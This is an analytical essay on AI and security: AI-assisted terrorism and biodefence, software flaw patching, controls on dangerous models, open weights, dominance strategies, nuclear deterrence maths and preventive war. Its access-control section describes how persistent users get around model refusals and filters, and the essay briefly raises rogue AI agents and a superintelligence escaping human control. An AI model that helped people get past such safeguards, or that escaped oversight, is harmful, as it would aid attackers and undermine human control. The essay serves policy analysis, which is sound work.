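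Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that AI could guide a group like Aum Shinrikyo through work that once required rare expertise, and so let it cause far more deaths. This is most plausible for biology, where small groups mostly lack skill rather than rare materials. Pathogens also copy themselves, so a small release can become a global disaster.

Much depends on whether advice can replace practice in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised test of this with 153 novices, some of whom could use AI models and the internet, and the rest only the internet. About 5% of those with AI and 7% of those without it completed the core set of laboratory tasks, which is no clear difference, but the AI users did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. The experiment used models from mid-2025,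 and people with some training might get more out of newer ones.

Even if CSIS is right about most terrorists, Hendrycks and colleagues could still be right to worry, because the risk of a catastrophe depends on a few unusual groups. CSIS itself considers cults and nihilists the bigger danger in biology, since they have no supporters to lose. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) treats the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism as the product of how often people attempt it, how often they succeed and how severe the results are. If each of these rose by 20%, expected harm would rise by about 73% (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 ≈ 1.73). The paper concludes that more wars among smaller powers would probably increase the harm, partly because of AI-assisted planning, but this conclusion is especially uncertain for biological attacks.

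Nobody has yet carried out a catastrophic attack with AI's help, so we have to rely on forecasts. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which Juelich co-wrote with Stephen Casper and others in October 2026, examines how specific mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments might contribute to such an attack. It sets out two hypothetical scenarios and nine predictions about how the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack of this kind may happen. The predictions are falsifiable, unlike most claims on either side of this debate.

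### Finding and fixing software flaws

AI is already very good at finding flaws in software and can often fix them. In August 2025 the American defence research agency DARPA held the final of a contest for automated systems that do both. The systems found 54 flaws planted for the contest and patched 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws.

Newer models are much stronger. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company withheld the model from the public and gave it to selected organisations so that they could repair their software first. At the time of the announcement, developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws.

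Fixing a flaw takes longer than finding it because people have to check that the patch doesn't break anything and then install it. Microsoft patched a flaw in Windows in March 2017, but two months later the WannaCry attack used it to infect more than 200,000 unpatched computers, including many in British hospitals. Hendrycks and colleagues call this delay "patch lag" and say it can last years or even decades in critical infrastructure. A power company may be unable to shut down its control system for an update, or the firm that wrote the software may no longer exist.

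Defenders may gain first where software updates itself, as web browsers do, especially if defenders get the best models before attackers. Attackers probably gain first against old systems in hospitals and water plants. Hendrycks and colleagues add that an attacker needs only one flaw, while defenders have to fix them all. This matters less if AI can check a program thoroughly before anyone uses it. But companies are also using AI to write new code very quickly, and that code has its own flaws.

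### Stopping an engineered disease

Many companies that make DNA to order compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. AI threatens this defence because it can design proteins that act like a known toxin but that screening software may not recognise. Wittmann and colleagues (2025), a team led by Microsoft scientists, tested this on computers and found that some tools missed many of the redesigned versions. They then worked with the tools' makers on updates, after which the tools caught on average 97% of the versions most likely to work.

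In that case AI helped the attacking side first, but the defenders caught up before the problem became public. They could because updating screening software is much faster than replacing the computers in a power station. Getting everyone to screen is slow. An attacker needs only one company that doesn't check its orders, and some laboratories have machines that make DNA on site.

If an attacker releases a disease, detecting it early can save many lives. If infections double every three days, finding the outbreak 15 days sooner means catching it five doublings earlier, with 1/32 as many cases. AI can search hospital records and genetic material from sewage for signs of something new. But somebody still has to collect and process the samples, and there is nothing to find until people are already ill, so defenders can shorten the attacker's head start but not eliminate it.

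AI may shorten vaccine development less than people hope. In January 2020, Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine about two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. American regulators authorised the vaccine that December, so designing it instantly would have saved about two days out of eleven months. Moderna spent most of the remaining time on trials and manufacturing. AI might help by picking better candidates or planning trials, but volunteers would still need weeks to build immunity, and factories would still have to make billions of doses. Governments could save more time by testing vaccines against whole families of viruses in advance and keeping factories ready.

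Until a vaccine arrives, people have to avoid catching the disease. Good respirators (tight-fitting masks) filter out airborne particles whatever germ they carry, so they can protect people from a disease that nobody has identified yet. Hospitals ran short of masks in early 2020 because factories could not suddenly make enough. AI does little to speed up production, so respirators give defenders a head start only if they buy them before an attack.

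Stockpiles of masks suit deterrence unusually well. They lower both p and B, and a government can publicize them without helping plotters, which isn't true of its surveillance. Rival governments also have little reason to fear them.

### Controlling who can use dangerous AI

Stockpiles and new factories can take years to build, which is one reason to keep the most dangerous AI away from attackers in the meantime. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, best known for proposing Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), Hendrycks and colleagues also propose limiting what terrorists are able to do, because their intentions are harder to influence.

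The plan starts with *compute security*, which means treating advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need licences and would record where each chip goes, and inspectors would check that it was still there. Chips could also report their rough location and switch themselves off if someone smuggled them abroad. This would make it harder for a group to train a powerful model of its own, but it wouldn't stop anyone from running a small model on a laptop.

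The plan's *information security* would protect a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because anyone who has them can run the model and remove its safeguards. Companies would limit which employees can reach the weights and watch for insiders who might leak them. Hendrycks and colleagues aim to keep out terrorists but not a rival superpower's best spies. They think stopping those spies would take years and drive away many foreign researchers, on whom American AI companies depend.

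*AI security* covers models that companies offer to the public. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and separate filters check what users ask and what the model answers. A virologist could still get help with a dangerous pathogen after proving who she is. Hendrycks and colleagues also want governments to test the safeguards and developers to be partly liable if someone uses their models to cause great harm.

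These safeguards stop many people but are less effective against persistent ones. If a safeguard blocks 99.9% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Boko Haram's trained users showed similar persistence. They shared methods, asked outside trainers for help after refusals and changed accounts. Identity checks would make it harder to keep returning under new accounts, and companies could share information about people they have banned.

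Attackers can also look for the company with the weakest safeguards. Tech Against Terrorism, which works with technology companies, tested 27 leading models on almost 2,500 prompts. About a third of the responses would have given an attacker usable help, according to Deutscher Präventionstag's *Extremist exploitation of AI is no longer hypothetical* (2026). One reason may be that developers have concentrated on the worst weapons. An opinion piece in Breaking Defense (2026) urges them to take conventional attacks about as seriously as chemical, biological and nuclear ones, and to hire experts on terrorism. That would presumably help against groups like Boko Haram, but it shouldn't come at the expense of safeguards against pandemics.

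### Models that anyone can download

A company's filters, identity checks and bans can't stop an attacker who runs a downloaded model on his own computer, and the company can't take the model back. In the Tech Against Terrorism test, downloadable models with their safeguards removed complied with almost every request.

The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* distinguishes what a model can do from what it will do. Safeguards affect only what it will do, so a model stripped of them is limited only by its ability, and models keep getting more capable. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek released a downloadable model in early 2025 that was comparable to one of OpenAI's. American companies moved ahead again within months, but a DeepSeek update soon brought its model close to theirs. Many attacks don't require the best model. Fishman points out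 that terrorists often accept poor accuracy, so a mediocre model that runs on simple equipment may be enough.

Hendrycks and colleagues want an international ban on releasing the weights of any model that matches an expert virologist. They would allow free release where a technology mainly helps defenders, but they think biology favours attackers too strongly. A ban would hurt scientists and small companies that use downloadable models because they are cheap and easy to adapt. Some of those users work on defence.

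Developers might be able to release models that never learned the most dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about dangerous biology from a model's training data. The resulting model did about as well on other subjects, and it resisted attempts to teach it the missing knowledge using 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of relevant text. It could still use such information if someone supplied it in a prompt, so filtering the training data helps most against people who don't know where to look.

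Even a perfectly enforced ban might only delay attackers. As methods improve, training a model of a given ability gets cheaper, so more groups will be able to afford one that is dangerous today. A delay of a year or two could still be very valuable if governments used it to fix old software and stockpile masks. Otherwise, attackers would eventually get the same help against the same weak defences.

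### Protection that concentrates power

Keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists also means fewer people have access to it. Under the plan in *Superintelligence Strategy*, mainly AI companies and a few governments would decide which virologists may ask about pathogens and which countries may buy chips. When Anthropic shared Mythos Preview with selected organisations, it protected a lot of widely used software, but a power company in a country with no access could not use the model to look for flaws in its own systems.

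Better coordination would probably tie the leading companies more closely to their governments. The national security expert Rebecca Hersman proposes a centre where AI companies and American officials would share secret information about threats and test models together, the Washington Examiner reports. The centre could help them notice a group like Boko Haram much sooner, but it could also make foreign governments more suspicious that an American chatbot is a tool of American intelligence.

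Hendrycks and colleagues try to avoid giving one country a monopoly. They want China to guard its own chips, and compare this to the American programme that helped Russia secure its nuclear material after the Soviet Union collapsed. Each side gains if the other keeps dangerous technology away from terrorists. Chow reports growing calls for the American and Chinese governments to discuss terrorist misuse in their talks on AI safety. If they agreed on strict controls, a doomsday cult would find it harder to get AI help with a pathogen, and most other countries would have to rely on Washington or Beijing for access to the best AI.

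## Whether one dominant AI power could prevent wars

Countries that rely on the United States or China for their best AI would have good reason not to fight either one. Some people hope a single power could get so far ahead in AI that nobody would expect to win a war against it, and that it could then keep the peace everywhere.

### The case for dominance

Governments often go to war because each side thinks it can win. If both knew who would win, the weaker side could usually do better by settling than by fighting and losing. If one state had overwhelmingly better AI, there would be little doubt about who would win. Even the fanatics in the earlier example, who attack only if their chance of success is above 1.5%, might then hold back.

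A dominant state could also protect people who can't protect themselves. One could have quickly ended Leopold II's rule over the Congo, for example. It could forbid invasions, disarm fanatical governments, and defend small countries so well that they would hardly need armies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes this as a move from anarchy, in which no authority stands above states and each has to look after itself, to hierarchy, in which a threatened state could call something like the police.

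No country has a lead that big today. Advocates expect one because AI may speed up AI research. According to IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a small lead could grow rapidly once one side automates that research, and the leader could turn it into economic and eventually military superiority. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI will probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. A century of progress took air forces from the biplanes of 1925 to the stealth aircraft and satellites of 2025, and the older force would quickly lose to the newer one. But MacAskill and Moorhouse expect less acceleration where progress depends on slow or expensive experiments, and an army also needs factories to build what the AI designs.

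### From the singleton to a slower frontier

Nick Bostrom, who proposed the vulnerable world hypothesis, calls the extreme form of dominance a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A democratic world government, a dictatorship or an AI could each be a singleton and end wars between states, but a bad singleton might last forever. The term "decisive strategic advantage" also comes from Bostrom, as Pimpale notes in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses it to mean a lead big enough to let a project take over the world and form a singleton. By 2025 he was exploring a less concentrated approach, in which people and governments around the world could buy shares in the companies that build the most powerful AI.

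Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, turned the idea into advice for the American government in June 2024. He argued that a lead of only months could be decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons. Once the United States was clearly going to win, he advised, it should offer China and other adversaries a deal in which they would accept limits on the spread of dangerous AI, and America would stay out of their affairs and share the benefits of superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) places this in a "dominance doctrine", which holds that the first to build sufficiently advanced AI will overpower everyone else.

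Aschenbrenner's plan includes an offer as well as a threat, but nobody could punish the state making the offer if it broke its word.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a gentler approach that October, in which a coalition of democracies would get ahead in AI and use its strength and the technology's benefits to win other countries over. He hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies permanently keep the upper hand they had at the end of the Cold War. Semafor reported in January 2026 that he was still arguing that democracies had to outpace autocracies, while moving carefully enough to avoid a catastrophe.

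*Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei called for an immediate slowdown on September 12, 2026, writing, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of rogue AI agents could take over the entire internet. He wanted democracies to agree on safety standards and then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly agreed. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said that Amodei was making a case for concentrating power in Anthropic.

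Amodei may still want a democratic lead. The same day, Anthropic's policy chief called for blocking sales of the most advanced chips to China, which could keep China behind even if American companies slowed down. But Amodei now seems to think that rushing to extend the lead could cause a disaster. Rendall and his co-authors share this worry. If a superintelligent AI escaped human control, it would sit at the top of the hierarchy, and it wouldn't matter much which country had built it.

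### One dominant state since 1991

After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States was far stronger than any other country. In 1999 the political scientist William Wohlforth argued that this made the world more peaceful. No country could hope to challenge America for leadership, so none would fight over it. The other major powers also had less reason to compete with each other, because America could tip the outcome of any contest between them.

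Nuno Monteiro replied in 2011 that this explains only why great powers don't fight each other. A weak state that opposes the dominant state has no powerful ally to protect it, so it can either give in or arm itself. If it arms itself, the dominant state may attack. Weak states may also fight each other when the dominant state doesn't care enough to stop them. By Monteiro's count, the United States was at war for 13 of the first 22 years after the Cold War.

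Wohlforth was right that no great powers fought each other directly in those years. But none had done so since the Korean War, even when there were two superpowers, so nuclear weapons may explain the peace better than American dominance does. American power reversed or stopped some smaller wars. In 1991 an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, and in 1995 NATO bombing helped end the war in Bosnia. When China fired missiles into the waters around Taiwan in 1996, President Clinton sent two aircraft carrier groups, and the crisis passed.

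Many other wars went ahead. Ethiopia and Eritrea fought from 1998 to 2000 over a border region of little value to anyone else, and tens of thousands of soldiers died. India and Pakistan fought in Kashmir in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons. The wars in Congo drew in many of its neighbours and killed perhaps millions of people, mostly through disease and hunger. Russia invaded Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014 and 2022. The United States itself invaded Afghanistan and Iraq.

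In some of these cases America had the power to intervene but not the will. In 1994, Hutu extremists in Rwanda murdered at least half a million people in about 100 days, many of them with machetes. A modest force might have saved many lives, but American soldiers had died in Somalia the year before, and the US government did not want to risk more deaths.

AI could change this by making it easier to intervene. If robots could have protected people in Rwanda, Clinton might have sent them. But the dominant state could also start wars of its own more easily, and every government it disliked would know that. This would raise those governments' qr, the chance that they are punished even if they refrain from attacking.

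Winning battles may also not be enough. Sam Winter-Levy, who studies AI and security at the Carnegie Endowment, told 80,000 Hours that America lost the wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan despite having far better technology than its enemies. He also noted that America did not use its early monopoly on nuclear weapons to attack the Soviet Union. Stalin blockaded West Berlin during that monopoly, so he evidently didn't expect a nuclear attack.

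North Korea may be the strongest evidence against the case for dominance. In 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing its main nuclear site, but a war could have killed huge numbers of people in Seoul, which is within range of North Korean artillery. The United States and North Korea made a deal instead, but it later collapsed, and North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006. The combined economy of the United States and South Korea is about a thousand times as large as North Korea's, according to Winter-Levy, yet the two allies have only a limited ability to coerce it.

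Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003. Eight years later NATO bombed its army during a civil war, and rebels killed its leader, Muammar Gaddafi. North Korean officials said this showed they had been right to keep their weapons. Since 1991 the United States has attacked Iraq, Serbia, Libya and Iran, none of which had nuclear weapons, but it has not attacked North Korea. An AI power that wanted to do better than the United States at preventing wars would need some way to deal with other countries' nuclear weapons.

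### What it would take to disarm a nuclear power

A country has a *second-strike capability* if its nuclear forces can survive an attack and retaliate. The political scientist James Fearon explains why this capability limits even a much richer enemy. He compares a war between major powers without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. Nuclear weapons make it more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can win even if it is much weaker, and a government fighting for its survival cares a great deal.

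Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that a state could gain a decisive strategic advantage over a nuclear-armed rival only by reducing the harm from retaliation to a level it could accept. It would probably have to destroy the rival's weapons before they launch, cut the links between the rival's leaders and forces, and shoot down any missiles that still get through.

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. They hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, where radar is nearly useless and ships and waves make a lot of noise. Some are so quiet that they have collided with each other. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, from magnetic sensors that detect steel hulls, and from satellites that look for tiny wakes on the surface. Underwater drones could add data, but the search would require an enormous number of them, many in waters where the other side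 could sabotage them. The other side could also jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater speakers.

AI seems better suited to finding missiles on trucks. Satellites and aircraft already collect more images than people can look through, and AI can search them quickly. It wouldn't have to find each truck's exact position, because an attacker could use nuclear warheads to destroy the whole area where the truck might be. The smaller that area, the fewer warheads the attacker would need. The defender could respond cheaply, for example by hanging nets over roads, building dummy trucks and driving the real ones faster.

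Cyberattacks on command systems are the most uncertain part, because nobody outside a few governments knows how vulnerable they are, and AI is getting very good at finding software flaws. A successful attack might give the attacker time to hunt for launchers. However, some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, and British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with orders to follow if an attack destroys the government. Attackers also can't test their malware on the real network, because the other side might mistake the test for the start of a war.

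Shooting down the surviving missiles is no easier. They travel at around 20 times the speed of sound, and a missile between America and Russia or China arrives in about half an hour. Winter-Levy says the United States is considering spending around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Attackers can add decoys, which are often much cheaper than interceptors. Even a perfect missile defense wouldn't stop a bomb delivered by underwater drone or smuggled in by truck.

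Winter-Levy and Lalwani conclude that AI probably won't end nuclear deterrence, though they are less confident if AI improves extremely fast. Fearon is more confident that it won't. In his chapter of the RAND volume *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that even a brilliant AI couldn't reliably estimate a disarming strike's chance of success, because the strike has thousands of steps that could each go wrong and nobody can rehearse it. The volume's editors, led by Jim Mitre of RAND, praise the chapter's sobriety but stress that leaders act on what they believe about AI, which may be wrong. Patell and Guest cite forthcoming work by Coates, who thinks that even a country with sole access to powerful AI would be unlikely to gain a decisive strategic advantage, because too many demanding technical conditions would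 have to hold.

Govind Pimpale disagrees, arguing in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) that a large lead in AI could make disarming strikes realistic by the mid-2030s.

Most of the sceptics' arguments rely on defenders deploying countermeasures in time, and some countermeasures are slow. Even modest changes to American warheads typically take a decade, according to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025). If MacAskill and Moorhouse are right, a submarine designed to serve for 40 years could face a century's worth of improvements in sensors within ten years. Nets and dummy trucks take much less time, but a defender has to know that it needs them. Winter-Levy warns that rivals might not notice if a country made a breakthrough in analysing data it already collects. There is some precedent for a temporary advantage. Soviet submarines were noisy and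 had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic, so from the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was often good at tracking them, though never good enough for a disarming strike.

The two sides also disagree on how to reason about inventions nobody has thought of yet. Fearon says that if AI can do anything the laws of physics allow, there are infinitely many possible threats and no sensible way to prepare for them, so he prefers to ask what even a superintelligence would struggle to do. Rendall and his colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to imagine and still be likely. They say people guessing whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power are like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

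Both have a point, but Fearon's matters more to a government deciding whether to attack. A president can't order a strike with a weapon that nobody has invented, and even if someone invents it, the president will have to decide whether to trust it without a full test.

### Three hundred warheads

Suppose a country has 300 nuclear warheads, roughly as many as France had in 2025, and an attacker has a 99% chance of stopping each one, either by destroying it before launch or intercepting it afterwards. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that none gets through is 0.99^300, or about 5%. On average, three would reach their targets.

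To have a 95% chance of stopping all 300 warheads, the attacker would need to stop each one with a reliability of 0.95^(1/300), or about 99.98%, which allows one failure in nearly 6,000 attempts.

An attacker could stop warheads more reliably if it had several independent ways to stop each one. Suppose it could destroy the warhead on the ground, block the launch order or shoot the missile down. If each method works 94.5% of the time, all three fail together only about once in 6,000 cases. But the failures may not be independent. If decoys fool the attacker's AI when it looks for launchers, similar decoys might also fool it when it looks for warheads in space.

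Warheads also succeed or fail in groups. If the country puts ten on each of 30 missiles, destroying a missile before launch stops all ten. With 99% reliability per missile, the chance of stopping everything is 0.99^30, or about 74%. The average number of warheads that get through is still three, but now the attacker usually loses nothing and occasionally loses ten cities. In the extreme case, a single breakthrough might reveal every submarine and truck at once. All 300 warheads would then survive or fail together, and the chance of stopping them all would be 99%.

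Common failures hurt the attacker in the same way. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the AI is wrong about something basic in the other side's forces, such as a secret set of launchers. However reliable the rest of the operation is, the chance of complete success can't exceed 95%. This is probably the hardest risk to estimate, because whatever the AI has missed will also be missing from its simulations.

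Strategists disagree about how much it matters if a few warheads get through. Many academics think that losing even a handful of cities would be so terrible that a nearly perfect strike is no more useful than a poor one. The American government has long taken a different view, called damage limitation, which treats losing two cities as much better than losing 20. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Winter-Levy and Lalwani, found it plausible that a leader would see an attack by five warheads very differently from one by 300. If the attacker had a 99% chance of stopping each of 300 warheads, independently of the others, it would have about a 92% chance of letting no more than five through.

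But a leader who started a war and lost three cities could not credibly claim to have kept the peace. Damage limitation makes more sense for a country that expects a nuclear attack anyway. A dominant power trying to prevent wars would presumably have to meet a much higher standard, especially since nuclear explosions in the enemy's country would also kill many people.

A small arsenal would be easier to stop completely. North Korea had around 50 warheads in 2025, according to outside estimates. If an AI power had a 99% chance of stopping each warhead, it would have about a 61% chance of stopping all 50. Raising the chance for each warhead to 99.9% would raise the overall chance to about 95%. So an AI power might be able to disarm a small nuclear state long before it could disarm Russia or China. Some of its targets would probably be governments it considers fanatical.

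### Disarming a fanatical government

A government that expects its enemy to destroy it has little reason to hold back its weapons. Suppose a fanatical regime values destroying an enemy city at 1,000, peace at 15, and being overthrown by the dominant power at −1,000. It has 300 warheads, and the dominant power can stop each one with 99.98% reliability, so the chance that at least one gets through is about 6%.

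In ordinary times, the regime thinks the dominant power will certainly overthrow it if it attacks (qa = 1) but will probably leave it alone otherwise (qr = 0.1). Attacking offers 0.05 × 1,000 = 50, and the added risk of overthrow subtracts 0.9 × 1,000 = 900, so deterrence works easily.

Now the dominant power demands that the regime give up its weapons. The regime expects to suffer Gaddafi's fate once it disarms, so qr rises to 0.98 and surrendering looks almost as bad as attacking. The threat now subtracts only 0.02 × 1,000 = 20, which leaves 30. That is more than 15, so the regime attacks, even though it thinks it has a 95% chance of hitting nothing.

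The dominant power could try to disarm the regime by surprise, without first making any demand. But a regime that expected this might spread out its weapons and let junior officers fire them, which would make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely. Other nuclear powers would also wonder whether they were next, and might act before the dominant power was ready for them.

Facing defeat in March 1945, Hitler ordered the destruction of Germany's own factories, bridges and railways, but his armaments minister, Albert Speer, worked to prevent much of it. A modern dominant power could encourage similar disobedience by promising safety to officers who refuse to launch, and AI might help it reach them. But the regime would probably have chosen those officers for their loyalty, and one loyal submarine crew might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

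Iraq in 1991 is a more encouraging example. Saddam Hussein had chemical weapons but did not use them against the coalition. American officials had warned him of terrible consequences if he did, and the coalition stopped well short of Baghdad, so he still had a government to lose. He stayed in power, and his forces killed tens of thousands of people while crushing uprisings in the south and north.

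A dominant power could offer a fanatical government a similar bargain by letting it survive as long as it attacks nobody and accepts inspections. This would probably be safer than forcing it to disarm, but it would leave the population at the regime's mercy. The regime would also have to believe that a country able to destroy it with little harm to itself would keep choosing not to.

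## Why rivals might attack before the advantage arrives

Rivals can badly hurt a state before it gains a decisive strategic advantage, but afterward they have to rely on its goodwill. A rival that doubts this goodwill may therefore consider a preventive attack, which means attacking now because it expects the other state to be stronger later. The two governments could go to war even though both would prefer peace.

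### A promise nobody can enforce

Two governments that agree on who would probably win a war should usually be able to settle instead of fighting. In 1995 Fearon gave two main reasons why governments sometimes fail to settle. They hide how strong they are and how much they care about the dispute, so they may disagree about who would win. They may also find a deal that suits both but expect one side to break it later, which is a *commitment problem*.

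Delaney argues in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* that both reasons apply to superintelligence. Satellites can show how big a rival's data centres are, but not which algorithms run inside them. The commitment problem is worse. When a state breaks a treaty, other countries normally punish it by cutting back trade or military cooperation, but they couldn't do much to a state with a decisive strategic advantage.

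The political scientist Robert Powell showed in 2006 that a large, rapid shift in power can cause a war even when both sides know everything about each other. In a simple version of his argument, two states dispute something worth 1 in each period. Each period counts for d times as much as the one before, so if d is 0.9, all periods together are worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The winner of a war keeps everything from then on, and each side loses c by fighting. The declining side would win with probability p1 now, or p2 if it waits one period.

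Fighting now is worth p1/(1 − d) − c to the declining side. If it waits, the most its rival can offer is everything in the current period, which is worth 1. After that the rival will offer only enough to stop it from fighting, and nothing at all if fighting would be worthless. So waiting is worth at most

1 + d·max(p2/(1 − d) − c, 0)

The results depend heavily on how far the declining side falls and how much a war costs.

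| Case (d = 0.9) | p1 | p2 | c | Fighting now | Waiting, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden collapse | 0.4 | 0.02 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Small decline | 0.4 | 0.35 | 1 | 3 | 3.25 |
| Sudden collapse, but war is ruinous | 0.4 | 0.02 | 5 | −1 | 1 |

In the first case, the declining side fights even though both sides would do better with a deal. War would be worth 3 to the declining side and 5 to its rival, wasting 2 of the 10 at stake. A permanent 40–60 split would give them 4 and 6. The rising side would gladly promise this, but one period later it could stop sharing, and the declining side would be too weak to enforce the deal.

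The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. If the declining side's chance of winning falls from 40% to 2% in five equal steps instead of one, the rising side can always offer enough to keep the peace, though it has to give up about 98% of the stakes in the first period. With four steps, even giving up everything isn't enough. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether AI progress comes as a sudden leap.

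The third case is meant to resemble nuclear war. Fighting is so destructive that the declining side prefers not to attack, even though it expects to lose nearly everything by waiting.

The model leaves out the possibility that the rising side slows down, shares its technology or is content with what it already has. It assumes that war settles the dispute for good, but a country can rebuild a bombed data centre. It also assumes that both sides know p1 and p2 exactly, but nobody knows how advanced AI would change the chance of winning a war. Leaders' consciences, allies and voters are left out too. The model shows that a war can start without anyone wanting one, but not how likely that is.

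### The dispute over how likely this is

Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage any rival that tries to dominate the world with AI. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) direct this argument at Americans who want to race to superintelligence. These Americans assume that the winner will get a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. But if China and Russia understand it too, they will see an American project as a threat to their survival, so the same assumptions that favor racing also give both countries a reason to attack.

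Full-scale nuclear war would be as bad for the attacker as losing the race. Katzke and Futerman think a rival might instead try a limited attack on data centres or chip factories, using hackers or conventional weapons, and hope it stays limited. In the model, suppose the attacker loses 1 if the attack stays limited and 5 if it leads to nuclear war. With the sudden collapse in the table, attacking is better than waiting as long as the chance of escalation is below 50%. If the attacker would lose 21 in a nuclear war, about twice the value of everything in dispute, the threshold is 10%.

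Katzke and Futerman see three ways the United States could race to build superintelligence without a serious risk of war. Its rivals could fail to realise what superintelligence means, but then they wouldn't be racing. The United States could hide the project, but that would be hard because a project that size uses a lot of electricity and chips, and Soviet spies got into even the Manhattan Project. Or China could think it had a good chance of winning, but that requires a race so close that neither side can slow down for safety without falling behind. Good security might even increase the risk of war, because a rival that can't steal the technology has more reason to bomb the project.

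A government might still race to build superintelligence out of fear. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20% chance that China will build one if America doesn't. If that government cares only about national survival, it will decide to build one.

They think this is a problem of trust and not a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by racing whatever the other does. In their example, both sides get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that its rival will too. But this result depends on winning being worth so little. If racing alone were worth 12 instead of 2, each side would race even if it trusted the other completely. People who expect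 to keep control of superintelligence, and to use it well, presumably think winning is worth much more than 2.

RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) are less worried about war. They examine three scenarios in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the conditions they consider most important: what kind of shift in power leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what losses it would bring, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is coming anyway. Leaders "might roll the iron dice" and attack if they thought they were about to be at the mercy of an enemy set on destroying them, and that they could prevent this without a general war.

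Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on advanced AI than to stop another state from getting one. This may be because the leader has more to lose than a state that is already behind, and a better chance of winning. In the model, a leader that would win a war with 90% probability today, but only 40% once its rival catches up, gets 8 from fighting and at most 3.7 from waiting when c is 1. So even a responsible state that got far ahead in order to keep the peace might bomb the state in second place.

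Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an attack. Burdette and Demelash estimate the risk of war, while the sabotage Hendrycks and colleagues expect includes secretly ruining a rival's training runs. Hacking costs much less than bombing and is easier to deny, so governments could hack their rivals often even if they hardly ever bombed them.

The remaining disagreement is mostly about how suddenly an advantage would arrive and whether leaders would see it coming. Delaney thinks that if only one country develops superintelligence, it is more than 50% likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage. One commenter on Delaney's essay puts the chance below 10%, and another expects superintelligence to look like a harmless commercial product for some time. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects progress to come in many small steps, with AI improving much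 faster in some fields than in others. A paper in Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* adds that first-mover advantages in war are easy to overstate because the other side adapts. If policymakers agree, they have less reason to attack early.

Some critics doubt that governments will have the foresight to act against a rival racing to build advanced AI. An article in AI Frontiers replies that national security officials will understand the stakes and that spies need little excuse to look at a rival's AI. That seems right about spying, but bombing another nuclear power's data centres is a much bigger decision, and officials would have to base it on a forecast.

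### What states did about other countries' bombs

Governments have faced a similar decision about nuclear weapons. On June 7, 1981, Israeli jets destroyed Osirak, a reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had bought from France. Israel's leaders feared that Iraq would use it to make a bomb. The attack fits the model well. A nuclear-armed Iraq would have greatly shifted the balance of power, and Israel risked little by attacking because Iraq was already at war with Iran and couldn't do much to retaliate. Syria didn't retaliate either when Israel destroyed a reactor there in 2007.

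It is less clear that the Osirak raid worked. Drawing on Iraqi sources, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that the reactor was poorly suited to making bomb material and that the raid led Saddam Hussein to start a far more serious programme in secret. Inspectors discovered how big it was only after the 1991 war. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and eight months later the United States was at war with Iran. An attack on AI data centres might also only delay the victim's work, while convincing it that it needs the technology even more.

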